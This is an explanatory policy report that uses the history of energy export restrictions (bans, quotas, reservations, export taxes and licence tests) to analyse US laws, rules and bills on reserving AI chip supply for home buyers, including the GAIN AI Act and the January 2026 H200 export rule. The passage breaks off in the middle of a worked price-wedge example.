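# What energy export restrictions predict about laws that reserve AI compute for the home market

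## What is a domestic-first energy regime, and how can it be compared with AI compute?

A domestic-first regime is a law or rule that gives home buyers priority over exports. Governments have long applied such rules to oil, natural gas, coal and motor fuel, usually when supplies ran short or prices jumped. The rules have included bans, quotas, reservations, export taxes and licence tests. Since 2025 US legislators and officials have drafted similar conditions for advanced AI chips, and one draft has become a binding rule. These chips provide compute, or processing capacity, which users can buy as hardware or rent through a cloud service. A home-priority compute law lets sellers export AI chips only after supplying home buyers or offering them the chips.

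Laws that reserve AI compute for the home market are too new to have much of a track record, but energy export restrictions go back decades. Whether their history is useful for predicting the effects of compute laws depends on how the energy restrictions worked and how similar chips are to oil.

### Five instruments

The strictest energy export restriction is an outright ban, and the best-known example ran in the United States from 1975 to 2015. In 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States over its support for Israel, and oil prices roughly quadrupled. The US government was already capping domestic oil prices. Producers can earn more by selling abroad when domestic prices are capped, so a cap without export limits tends to reduce domestic supply. To prevent this, Congress directed the president to prohibit crude exports in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975,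 according to the Congressional Research Service's background paper *U.S. Crude Oil Export Policy* (2014).

The US ban on crude oil exports had exceptions from early on. *Changing Markets* (Ebinger and Greenley, 2014), a Brookings Institution report that argued for repeal, describes several: swaps for foreign oil of similar quantity and quality, oil that crossed a neighbouring country and came back, and established trade with Canada and Mexico. In 1981 President Reagan lifted the limits on exporting refined products such as gasoline, so for the next 34 years refiners could export diesel made from crude that drillers generally could not export. Congress repealed the crude ban on 18 December 2015 but left the president power to restrict exports again, for up to a year at a time, in an emergency or if exports cause shortages and job losses at home.

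A quota lets exports continue up to a ceiling. China's government issues export allowances for refined fuel in batches and divides them among companies. The first batch for 2026 was 19 million tons of gasoline, diesel and jet fuel, according to Yap and Liu's *China maintains stable fuel export quotas for first batch of 2026*. Two state companies, Sinopec and CNPC, received 13.76 million tons, and the large private refiner Zhejiang Petrochemical received 1.56 million. A fourth batch of nearly 4 million tons in October brought the 2026 total to the 2025 level, according to Reuters' *China asignó casi cuatro millones de toneladas de cuotas de exportación* (2026).

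Chinese refiners that hold an export quota can still be barred from shipping. On 12 March 2026, with war in the Middle East disrupting crude supplies, Beijing ordered refiners to stop that month's fuel exports immediately, according to four people with knowledge of the order cited in Business Recorder's *China orders immediate ban on March fuel exports, sources say* (2026). The government eased the curbs in July, briefly halted exports around the October holiday, and now reviews shipments month by month in addition to requiring a quota, according to Reuters' *China to resume October fuel exports after a brief halt* (2026). A senior official at a state refiner, quoted in S&P Global's *China yet to restrict refined oil product export despite tight domestic supply* (2026), said the government could impose new curbs at any time with "just a phone call."

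A reservation, also called a domestic market obligation, leaves exports free but obliges producers to sell a set share of output at home. Western Australia has had some form of it since the North West Shelf project of 1979, which produces liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas that exporters chill into a liquid so that ships can carry it. The state fixed the share at 15 per cent in October 2006. Gas then fuelled 60 per cent of its electricity, and contracts for North West Shelf gas were due to run out in 10 to 15 years, according to the WA Government's *State Government's domestic gas reservation policy released* (2006). Three later details, from the WA Government's *WA Domestic Gas Policy*, affect how heavily the duty weighs:

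- The 15 per cent applies over the life of a project and not to each year.
- The state and the exporter agree the terms before the project starts.
- Buyers and sellers negotiate the price privately, so the rule guarantees a quantity and promises nothing about cost.

The duty also skips gas that a company liquefies offshore, as Shell does on its Prelude vessel.

In November 2007 Argentina's economy ministry issued Resolution 394, which set a sliding tax on crude exports. Once the world price passed about $61 a barrel, the exporter kept $42 and the state took the rest, which came to $48 at a world price of $90. The tax held down the domestic price, because a driller who could clear only $42 a barrel on exports would accept roughly $42 from an Argentine refiner. Unlike a ban, it also raised money for the treasury. A separate rule from 2004 already required exporters to show that they had first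 offered their crude to domestic buyers.

Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, companies need federal approval to export natural gas from the United States, and the Department of Energy must grant it unless it finds that the exports would be inconsistent with the public interest. Since 1992, approval has been automatic for exports to countries that have a suitable free-trade agreement with the United States. For exports to other countries, officials consider factors that include the domestic price of gas. The department approved exports from the Sabine Pass terminal in Louisiana on those terms in May 2011. Without any change to the statute, the Biden administration paused decisions on new applications in January 2024 while it reviewed the test, and the Trump administration resumed them a year later.

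These instruments differ in strictness, but their predictability may matter more to a company deciding whether to build. A Western Australian exporter knows its 15 per cent obligation before it starts building. A Chinese refiner with a valid quota can suddenly lose a month's exports, and an American gas developer can wait a year because an election is coming. A government could copy any of the five for chips, and its choice among them would probably matter as much as the decision to restrict.

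### Keeping a good at home versus keeping it from a rival

Governments usually adopt these measures because they face or fear shortages at home. China manages its fuel exports to balance its own market. Russia's government gave much the same reason when it extended a ban on diesel exports to 31 January 2027, according to Enerdata's *Russia prolongs diesel export restrictions until January 2027* (2026).

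Unlike a domestic-first control, a denial control restricts exports to keep a good from a rival, whether or not domestic buyers want it. US regulations separate the two explicitly. *Short Supply Controls*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs the controls on AI chips, implements laws that do not rest on national security or foreign policy grounds. The rules now cover a few remaining goods, including unprocessed western red cedar and petroleum products from old naval reserves. (Crude oil was on the list until the Bureau removed it after the repeal.) An exporter of restricted cedar needs a licence for every destination, and the regulation explicitly includes Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, all US allies. A trade association or union can also petition for controls on scrap metal, on the ground that exports have raised domestic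 prices or caused a shortage.

The list of destinations is a decent first test of whether a rule is a denial control or a short-supply control. Under a denial control, a shipment to an ally is harmless or even welcome, but under a short-supply control it is a problem because it takes the good away from home buyers as much as a sale to an enemy would. A denial control succeeds if the rival goes without the good, whereas a domestic-first regime succeeds if home buyers get more of it or pay less for it.

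In practice, these motives are mixed. A paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center describes the original decision to ban crude exports as geopolitical, aimed at the power of Persian Gulf producers, though the ban looks like a simple response to scarcity. A restriction meant to protect home prices can also become leverage over other countries. In October 2026 the Trump administration told European countries to release their own diesel stocks or face a ban on buying American diesel (Rao, 2026, *EU faces diesel shortage as major refiners ban exports*).

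Ebinger and Greenley go further and question the scarcity itself. They argue that the United States never physically ran out of oil after 1973, that price and allocation controls caused the shortages, and that the memory of those shortages left a "scarcity mindset" in Congress and among consumers that outlasted the conditions behind it. They were arguing for repeal, and the embargo did happen. Still, it is worth asking how much of any claimed shortage, including one of chips, comes from supply and how much from the rules around it.

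### Price wedge, elasticity and pass-through

The price wedge is the gap between the home price and the world price that an export restriction creates. Some gap exists even without a restriction, because moving oil costs money. The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, put the full cost of exporting a barrel of US crude at $6 to $8, a figure cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113*. If home crude sells for $15 below the world price, $6 to $8 of that gap would remain under free trade, so the restriction can account for at most the other $7 to $9. It may account for less if something else, such as a missing pipeline, also limits exports.

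A large wedge gives sellers a constant incentive to export. Delegates at an oil conference in September 2026 estimated that Chinese refiners could make $20 to $30 on each barrel of gasoil (diesel) they sold abroad, according to S&P Global. That is a profit margin and not quite a wedge, but it gives a sense of how strong the incentive to export more than a quota allows can be.

Elasticity measures how strongly the quantity supplied or demanded responds to price. If a 10 per cent fall in price leads producers to cut output by 5 per cent, the elasticity of supply is 0.5. Elasticities decide whether a restriction delivers cheap goods or just fewer of them, and a made-up example shows how. Suppose a country produces 100 barrels a day, uses 60, exports 40, and then bans exports. The home price has to fall until home buyers want everything that producers still care to pump. If both sides respond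 in a straight line, then:

*fall in price = (production − home use) ÷ (demand elasticity × home use + supply elasticity × production)*

If both elasticities are 0.5, the home price falls by 40 ÷ (30 + 50), or one half. Production falls to 75 barrels, and home buyers use all of them. Existing wells keep pumping after the price falls, but over some years drillers cancel new ones, which raises the supply elasticity to, say, 1.5. The home price is then only 40 ÷ (30 + 150), or 22 per cent, below its level before the ban, so most of the discount has gone. Production is down by a third to about 67 barrels, and home buyers get only 7 more than they did before the ban.

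The example leaves out shipping costs and assumes that the country is too small to move the world price, which is false for the big exporters. When Donald Trump backed a ban on US diesel exports in September 2026, economists said it could help Americans in the short term but would probably raise prices globally (Walker, 2026, *Trump backs ban on diesel exports*).

Pass-through is the share of a change in an input's price that reaches the final consumer. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so a $10 fall in the price of crude is worth about 24 cents a gallon. If the price at the pump drops by 6 cents, pass-through is 25 per cent and firms in between have kept the other 18 cents. Pass-through mattered under the US crude ban because refiners could buy discounted American crude and sell the gasoline at home or abroad. Many independent refiners opposed repeal because they benefited from the discount. With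 chips, the firms in between would be cloud companies and AI developers.

### What AI compute consists of

Training and running a large AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors working together. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. All four rely on foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of them in Taiwan and a smaller share in Arizona. The US government can still restrict exports of these chips because its rules cover goods that American firms design or that factories make with American technology. In energy terms, it is as if Washington regulated the sale of oil from wells that lie mostly in another country.

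A finished processor also can't work without very fast memory right beside it. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stacks and the processor together on one base, a step called advanced packaging. Three companies make almost all of the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. TSMC does much of the packaging. The scarcest of these stages limits output in any quarter, and which stage is scarcest changes over time. In 2023 packaging held back deliveries, and by late 2025 demand for AI memory was pushing up the price of ordinary computer memory as well. A new plant takes years to build and equip, so the short-run elasticity of supply is low, and a higher price mostly changes who gets the chips.

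Buyers get computing capacity in different ways. A few very large firms, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, buy chips in bulk and install them in their own data centres, which also need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Several of them rent out part of that capacity, by the hour or on contracts that run for years, as do specialist firms such as CoreWeave. Most AI developers rent. Everyone else pays for a model's answers without dealing with chips. A company in Jakarta can therefore use a processor in Virginia, whereas diesel has to be delivered to the place where it is burned.

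### Reasoning from barrels to chips

A mechanism seen in energy markets can also apply to AI compute if the same conditions hold. The method is to find an effect in the energy record, work out what it depended on, and check whether AI compute meets those conditions. Energy figures do not carry over directly, so a $30 discount on crude cannot be used to estimate the discount on a processor.

The shale boom after 2010 produced very light oil, while many US refineries ran on heavy crude. Ebinger and Greenley argue that keeping this oil at home forced producers to sell it at a discount to refiners poorly equipped to use it. A restricted good helps home buyers only to the extent that they can use it. For chips, that depends on whether American buyers have the powered data centres to install those that would otherwise have been exported, and whether they want those particular models. The energy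 case suggests a real gain at home if both conditions hold, and unsold stock and a lower price for the maker if they don't. Finding out whether they hold requires data from the chip market.

Energy and AI compute clearly differ in some ways. Crude left in the ground can still be extracted next year, but unused time at a chip factory is lost. Fuel burns once, whereas a chip works for several years and loses value as better ones arrive, so a chip export rule acts on additions to an existing stock. Renting compute across borders has no energy counterpart, so the energy record is little help in predicting the effects of restricting it.

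The effects of energy export restrictions are also hard to isolate because governments impose them during shocks. In *Chokepoint*, Angeles and Sancho (2026) tracked the trade measures that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main oil route, during the Iran war. By 18 June 2026 they had counted 48 new export barriers, on food and fertiliser as well as fuel, and 94 domestic subsidies. A separate tally counted 53 measures to manage prices, such as caps and tax cuts. If fuel in a country that restricted its export is more expensive in May than in February, the war may have caused the rise, and the restriction may have limited it. If fuel is cheap again by the following year, the restriction may have had nothing to do with the fall. A fair test needs a similar country that experienced the same shock but did not restrict exports.

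Western Australia's 2006 rule is cleaner evidence on this point, because the state adopted it when there was no emergency, in anticipation of contracts expiring a decade or more later. Chips are a further complication because their shortage has a different cause. The fuel shocks of 1973 and 2026 were losses of supply that could end when oil flowed again, whereas compute is short because demand has outrun a growing supply, and nobody can say when that will end.

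Other events can also overlap with a restriction that has been in place for years. The US crude ban dated from 1975, but the large gap between American and world prices opened only around 2011, so the ban alone cannot explain it. US production grew by nearly 80 per cent between January 2010 and April 2015, in places with too few pipelines. The Congressional Research Service attributes the gap, which reached $30 a barrel at its widest, mainly to that shift in production and the resulting bottlenecks. The ban contributed by preventing producers from relieving the glut through exports. For most of the time it was in force, it had constrained very little, because the country was short of oil and had little reason to export it.

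The exports that repeal newly allowed were too small to have closed the price gap by themselves. The gap was under $1 in January 2016, weeks after repeal, but by 19 February only three cargoes, about 1.7 million barrels in all, had gone to destinations the ban had blocked. That is less than a fifth of one day's US production.

Finally, researchers tend to study well-known failures more than policies that work without attracting notice. The Congressional Research Service notes that government, industry and non-profit bodies published numerous studies of the crude ban in 2014 and 2015, when Congress was debating repeal and companies were lobbying for it. The ban had drawn little interest in the decades when it made little difference, so a survey of that literature would show export bans at their most costly. Western Australia's policy has drawn far less attention outside Australia, although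 it has lasted longer than the US ban did and was updated in 2006, 2011 and 2020, according to the state's industry department, JTSI (2025). Australia's federal government has now announced a national reservation of 20 per cent, to start in July 2027, according to OE Digital's *Export Curbs Should not Harm Australia's Biggest LNG-producing State* (2026).

Survival and imitation do not prove that a policy has succeeded, though. Much of the accessible account of the Western Australian policy comes from the government that runs it, and the premier who announced the 15 per cent share in 2006 said in the same statement that reservation had worked well until then. That claim would need to be checked against price and investment figures from outside that government.

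## Which laws and bills reserve AI compute for home buyers?

No US law in force gives American buyers a general first claim on AI chips. Congress considered one in 2025 and dropped it. A few weeks later, the Commerce Department attached similar conditions to exports of one class of older chips to China, and those conditions are the closest thing to a home-priority compute law now in force. Of the other measures often discussed alongside these, some favour the home country by limiting where companies can put their chips, while others aim only to keep chips from China. A few words in a clause can determine whether US buyers get priority over Chinese buyers only or over all foreign buyers.

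### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, is the most complete bill American legislators have drafted to give home buyers priority for AI compute. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put the first version into the Senate's defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so legislators add measures to it that might not pass alone. Representative John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, drafted the second version in October 2025.

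Moolenaar's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), requires a licence to sell an advanced data-centre chip to any buyer located in a "country of concern" or with its headquarters or parent company there. Countries of concern are those under a US arms embargo, including China, and a few others under heavier sanctions. The thresholds for an advanced chip are low enough to include the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The seller must certify in each application that it has given "United States persons" a right of first refusal, and officials must deny any application without that certificate.

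The bill's right of first refusal goes well beyond the usual meaning of the phrase. To certify it, a seller must meet five conditions:

1. It has published a notice and given US persons at least 15 days to ask about buying the chips.
2. It gives preference to any US person who wants any quantity on the terms offered, as long as that buyer takes real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days.
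3. It has no backlog of US requests for that chip or a comparable one.
4. It can't reasonably foresee that the export will create a backlog, or reduce production capacity serving US buyers, in the next 12 months.
5. It isn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than US buyers get.

The first two resemble Argentina's old rule requiring oil exporters to show they had first offered their crude at home. The third would probably restrict exports the most. Under the bill's definition, a single unfilled request is a backlog if the buyer has documented a quantity, a price and a delivery date and the seller can't meet it within standard lead times. An American university still waiting for 50 comparable chips could therefore hold up a sale of 50,000 to a Chinese cloud company, even if the university didn't want the chips being sold. The clause would come close to banning sales to China during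 a long shortage but would have little effect in a glut.

Much then depends on the phrase about standard lead times. If every customer waits nine months for a new processor, a seller could argue that nine months is standard, so nobody is in a backlog. The bill left such questions to regulations, which officials would have had 120 days to write after consulting the public. They would also have had to decide how much a seller must reveal about its pending Chinese sales, and when a sale could go ahead because an American request was not made in good faith. This exception matters because a US company that competes with Alibaba would have a motive to ask for chips it didn't need.

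The bill also barred officials from choosing among American buyers who wanted the same chips. A start-up could have gotten ahead of a Chinese company, but it would have had no better claim than Microsoft. Legislators who hoped to help smaller buyers would have had to rely on sellers to do so.

The House version does not cover chips sold to friendly countries. Suppose a chipmaker sells 60 of every 100 chips at home, 30 to allies and 10 to China. Only the 10 for China fall under the right of first refusal. A company in Texas would have no claim on the other 30, even if it were waiting for chips because those had gone to Frankfurt and Riyadh. The US rules on red cedar cover exports to allies too. Judged by its list of destinations, the House bill is a denial control that includes a home-priority test.

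One clause would have made exports easier. A "trusted" US operator could have sent chips without the usual licence to any country that was not a country of concern, as long as it kept owning and controlling them there. To qualify, the operator would have had to meet security standards, pass a yearly audit or attestation, and be no more than 10 per cent owned by entities from countries of concern. It would also have had to keep at least half of its total processing power in the United States. The bill therefore favoured the home market in two ways, by giving US buyers priority in buying chips and by requiring trusted operators to keep a minimum share of their processing power at home.

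The Senate version was broader, at least in its stated aims. As Banks first proposed it, the bill declared a policy of restricting exports of advanced AI chips to foreign buyers in general while American buyers were waiting for the same chips, which is a true short-supply policy. Nvidia objected that it never shorted its American customers to serve foreign ones, and compared the bill to the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had tried to impose.

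The Senate passed its defence bill in October 2025 with the GAIN AI Act included, but negotiators from the two chambers left the act out of the final text in December. Nvidia had lobbied to remove it with White House backing, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). At a Senate hearing a year later, Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The figure is his own claim, and it doesn't show whether the lobbying or the president's own preference, which both favoured removal, decided the matter. Also in December 2025, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export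 policy* (2026).

### The January 2026 rule for H200-class chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out this decision in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule moved applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rule sets ceilings on memory speed and on total processing performance, a score that multiplies how many calculations a chip can do each second by the length of the numbers it works on. Applications for chips above either ceiling still face a presumption of denial.

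The rule therefore loosened a denial control, and the home-priority conditions were the price of doing so. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must certify four things about supply:

- There is enough of the product in the United States.
- The exports won't delay any existing or new order from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times.
- Foundry capacity that would have made similar or better chips for US users won't go to making chips for China.
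- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau, measured in processing power, stay at or below 50 per cent of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States.

The condition on delays covers any advanced chip that the exporter sells, so in principle a late delivery of Blackwells in Ohio could block a shipment of H200s to Shenzhen. The condition also has the same weakness as the GAIN AI Act, because a customer who waits the normal time doesn't count as delayed, no matter how long the normal time has become.

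The foundry condition covers the scarce factory lines that make the processors, but not the fast memory mounted beside them. Nvidia uses the same type of memory in the H200 and in Blackwell. If memory is the bottleneck in a given quarter, building an H200 for China could use up memory that a Blackwell for Texas needs, without diverting any foundry capacity. The ban on delays might still cover that case, but only if someone could trace the delay to the export.

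The 50 per cent cap is easier to check. It is based on everything the seller has shipped of that product to US users since launch, up to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered one million H200s to users in the United States by then, it could send up to 500,000 to China, so China's share of the two countries' combined total can't exceed one third. Once American customers have moved on to newer chips, the US total stops growing and so does the quota. The cap limits how many chips China gets but doesn't reserve any new ones for American buyers. It is based on past sales, whereas Western Australia's duty covers gas that companies have yet to produce.

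The rule and the bill also differ on who counts as a home buyer. The rule's definition fits a policy of keeping computing power on American soil. It covers customers in the United States who will use the chips there, including a European company's data centre in Virginia but not an American company's data centre in Ireland. The bill's definition fits a policy of favouring American firms. It covers US persons, which in export law includes companies organised under US law, so the bill would also have helped Microsoft buy chips for Ireland.

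A tariff operates alongside these conditions. The case-by-case route is open only to chips exported from the United States, although TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chips must therefore enter the country for testing, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China. In effect this is an export tax, like Argentina's on crude. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports. At equal prices Nvidia would earn about a quarter less on a chip for Alibaba than on one for a buyer in Texas, so the tariff gives it a reason to serve US customers first even without any certificate.

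BIS checks the certificates using data that the exporter supplies. The rule commits the bureau to confirming the relevant parts routinely, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. An independent American laboratory must also review every shipment, but it tests only whether the chips match their stated technical specifications, and it can do so on a sample. It does not see the exporter's order book. American buyers have no formal part in the process, since the rule has no public notice like the one in the GAIN AI Act and no equivalent of the petitions that scrap-metal users can file under the short-supply rules. A buyer would therefore struggle to find out whether a Chinese order had delayed its own.

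There is also some doubt about how closely the bureau has checked. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Fast approvals aren't necessarily careless, but a certificate written by the applicant and checked by a hurried agency is weak assurance that no American order was delayed.

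In July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had stopped shipping them, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet firms had each received about 10,000 chips.

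Beijing seems to have been the tighter constraint. The Chinese government restricts H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. At $20,000 or more apiece, the $2.4 billion in sales would pay for at most 120,000 chips. If the count of 600,000 is right, most of the stored chips must belong to other quarters' sales or to deals that Nvidia hadn't yet booked. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the 50 per cent cap covers chips sent there. If all 600,000 left the United States under licence, the cap implies that Nvidia had already shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American users.

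Nobody outside BIS and the companies can tell whether the supply conditions ever stopped a sale. The US crude export ban was also untested for most of the time it was in force. Because China was holding back imports, ten months of the January rule can't show how the rule would affect American buyers if Chinese buyers were free to compete with them.

### Rules about where compute may sit

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, restricted exports by destination and did not set the order in which sellers served buyers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a near-total ban, and every other country had a ceiling on the processing power it could import without special authorisation.

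Big American cloud companies could avoid many separate licences by obtaining one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 50 per cent of their total AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than 25 per cent outside the group of close allies and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of one million chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, but only 70,000 in each country, so it would have needed at least four countries to place them all.

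The 50 per cent floor is a reservation, but it applies to the company that buys and runs the equipment, not to the producer. It restricts only where the capacity is located, so customers abroad can still rent it. The floor did not depend on whether American buyers were short of chips. Its aim was to keep most of the capacity, and the most capable AI systems, within reach of US law, so the rule is closer to denial than to short supply. The House version of the GAIN AI Act later used nearly the same 50 per cent floor for its trusted operators.

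The rule never operated as written. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. In May 2026 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the rule was still legally in effect because the department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, although many accounts say the rule ended on the day of the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

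BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, in a regulation mostly about Chinese companies' remote use of data centres in third countries. The regulation removed most of the rule but kept worldwide US control over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for companies based in the United States. BIS justified these requirements by the risk of chips leaking to China, so they are denial controls, though the exclusion gives American operators an edge over local ones.

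So for 18 months, a company planning a data centre in India faced a rule that was formally in place but not enforced, and that officials had promised to replace without describing the replacement.

In early March 2026, the press reported the most ambitious replacement, a draft that would have required licences for AI chip exports to nearly every country. For large purchases, officials were considering making approval depend on foreign investment in the United States. This would have been a new kind of home preference, under which large foreign buyers could get chips if they helped pay for American capacity. Washington had already struck a similar bargain in May 2025, when the United Arab Emirates agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as those it would build at home with US chips. Of the five energy instruments, an export tax comes closest to this arrangement, but here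 the payment would go into data centres instead of the treasury.

The draft did not become law. BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule was officially described as a replacement for the Diffusion Rule that would streamline exports of American AI technology. The dates suggest that it was the reported draft, although the withdrawal notice doesn't confirm this. The licence requirements that BIS adopted in November cover far fewer countries and don't require investment.

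### The bills in the 2027 defence package

Congress has since returned to the defence bill with different measures. Banks announced in July 2026 that he had secured a place for his AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act are grouped with it. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for all three for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. By Faisal's account, the measures needed only Scott's approval to join the package, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed.

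The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses Chinese firms' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

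A simple way to classify these bills is to ask what each would do if Nvidia had a large stock of Blackwell chips that no American wanted to buy. Nvidia could easily meet the GAIN AI Act's conditions and resume exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act would still forbid the sale, Commerce would still track the chips under the Chip Security Act, and the MATCH Act would still keep chipmaking machines out of China. As Faisal describes them, these last three bills don't depend on American demand, so they are denial controls. They might free some chips for home buyers as a side effect, but buyers in Tokyo or Abu Dhabi could take those chips just as easily.

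Banks sponsored both the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, moving since 2025 from a bill that would let China buy whatever Americans didn't need to one that would refuse China the best chips. Huang appears to have softened his opposition, since Banks challenged him at the December hearing for supporting the legislation after fighting its predecessor. The administration is less keen to restrict less advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips bound for China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

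None of the three bills is law as of 5 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, and negotiators expected to release the final text within days, so enactment looks likely. But the GAIN AI Act was also in the Senate's defence bill and was dropped at the same stage.

### Home priority in Europe and Taiwan

The European Union can give home buyers priority for chips, but only in an emergency. Under the European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, member governments acting through the Council can declare a supply crisis if the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it. The Commission may then send priority orders to certain chip factories in the EU, mainly those that accepted this duty in return for special status or public money. The factories must put these orders ahead of existing contracts, at a fair price, and the chips go to critical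 sectors such as health care, energy and transport.

This measure works like a reservation that takes effect only when a crisis is declared. It doesn't ban exports, though foreign customers could have to wait longer for their orders. It matters little for AI compute at present because no European factory makes leading AI processors. Even the plant that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make much older types of chip. Europe could therefore order its factories to serve hospitals first without gaining a claim to any Nvidia Blackwell processors.

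Taiwan restricts the export of its chipmaking technology but lets the chips themselves leave freely. Under a policy known as N-1, TSMC's plants abroad could use only manufacturing technology at least one generation behind its newest at home. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials described a stricter version, N-2, which requires a gap of two generations. The policy keeps the know-how and the newest production lines on the island, while TSMC sells most of its advanced output to American designers. Its purpose is partly economic and partly security, since many Taiwanese believe that the world's reliance on their factories makes other countries more likely to defend them.

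Congress can use a home-priority law to decide who gets first call on Nvidia's output, but Taiwan has its own home-first rule for the newest lines that produce it. Putting those lines in Arizona would require the Taiwanese government's consent as well as TSMC's money.

The table sorts the measures as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Instrument | Countries covered | What triggers it | In force? |
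|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, House text | Licence test with right of first refusal; home priority inside a denial control | Countries of concern, including China | A US buyer's request, or a current or foreseeable US backlog | No; Congress left the act out of the defence bill in December 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act, first Senate text | Licence test with home priority | Foreign buyers in general, as a statement of policy | US buyers waiting for the same chips | No; same fate |
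| January 2026 rule | Licence test, 50% cap and a 25% tariff; home priority inside a denial control | China and Macau | An application to export H200-class chips | Yes, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licences, country ceilings and a 50% US floor for large US operators | Nearly all, in three groups | Exporting chips or placing them abroad | No; unenforced from May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
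| March 2026 draft | Worldwide licences tied to investment in the US | Nearly all | A large foreign purchase | No; BIS withdrew what was probably the same rule |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban for at least 18 months, then review by Congress; denial | China and other countries of concern | The chip's performance and the buyer's country | No; expected in the 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring; denial | Foreign destinations generally | Shipment of an advanced AI chip abroad | No; same bill |
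| MATCH Act | Limits on chipmaking equipment and servicing; denial | China | Sale or servicing of restricted machines | No; same bill |
| European Chips Act | Priority orders; home priority | Applies to factories in the EU | A declared supply crisis | Yes, as a crisis power |
| Taiwan's N-1 and N-2 policy | Limit on manufacturing technology used abroad; home priority for know-how | All foreign sites | A plan to build an advanced plant abroad | Yes; officials described the move to N-2 in late 2025 |

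## Who gained when energy exports were restricted?

A ban on crude oil exports moves money from the companies that produce oil to the companies that refine it. Drivers are likely to get a share only if refiners can't sell their gasoline and diesel abroad. Refiners could still export those fuels under the US crude ban, and economists who studied the period found that cheap American crude did little or nothing to lower prices at the pump.

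### A worked example of the price wedge

This example uses invented figures, ignores shipping costs, and assumes a country too small to move the world price. The country's wells produce 10 million barrels of crude a day. At the world price of $60 a barrel, its own refiners buy 7 million barrels and foreign buyers take the other 3 million. Home refiners can't pay less than $60, because a producer who gets a lower bid can export the oil instead.

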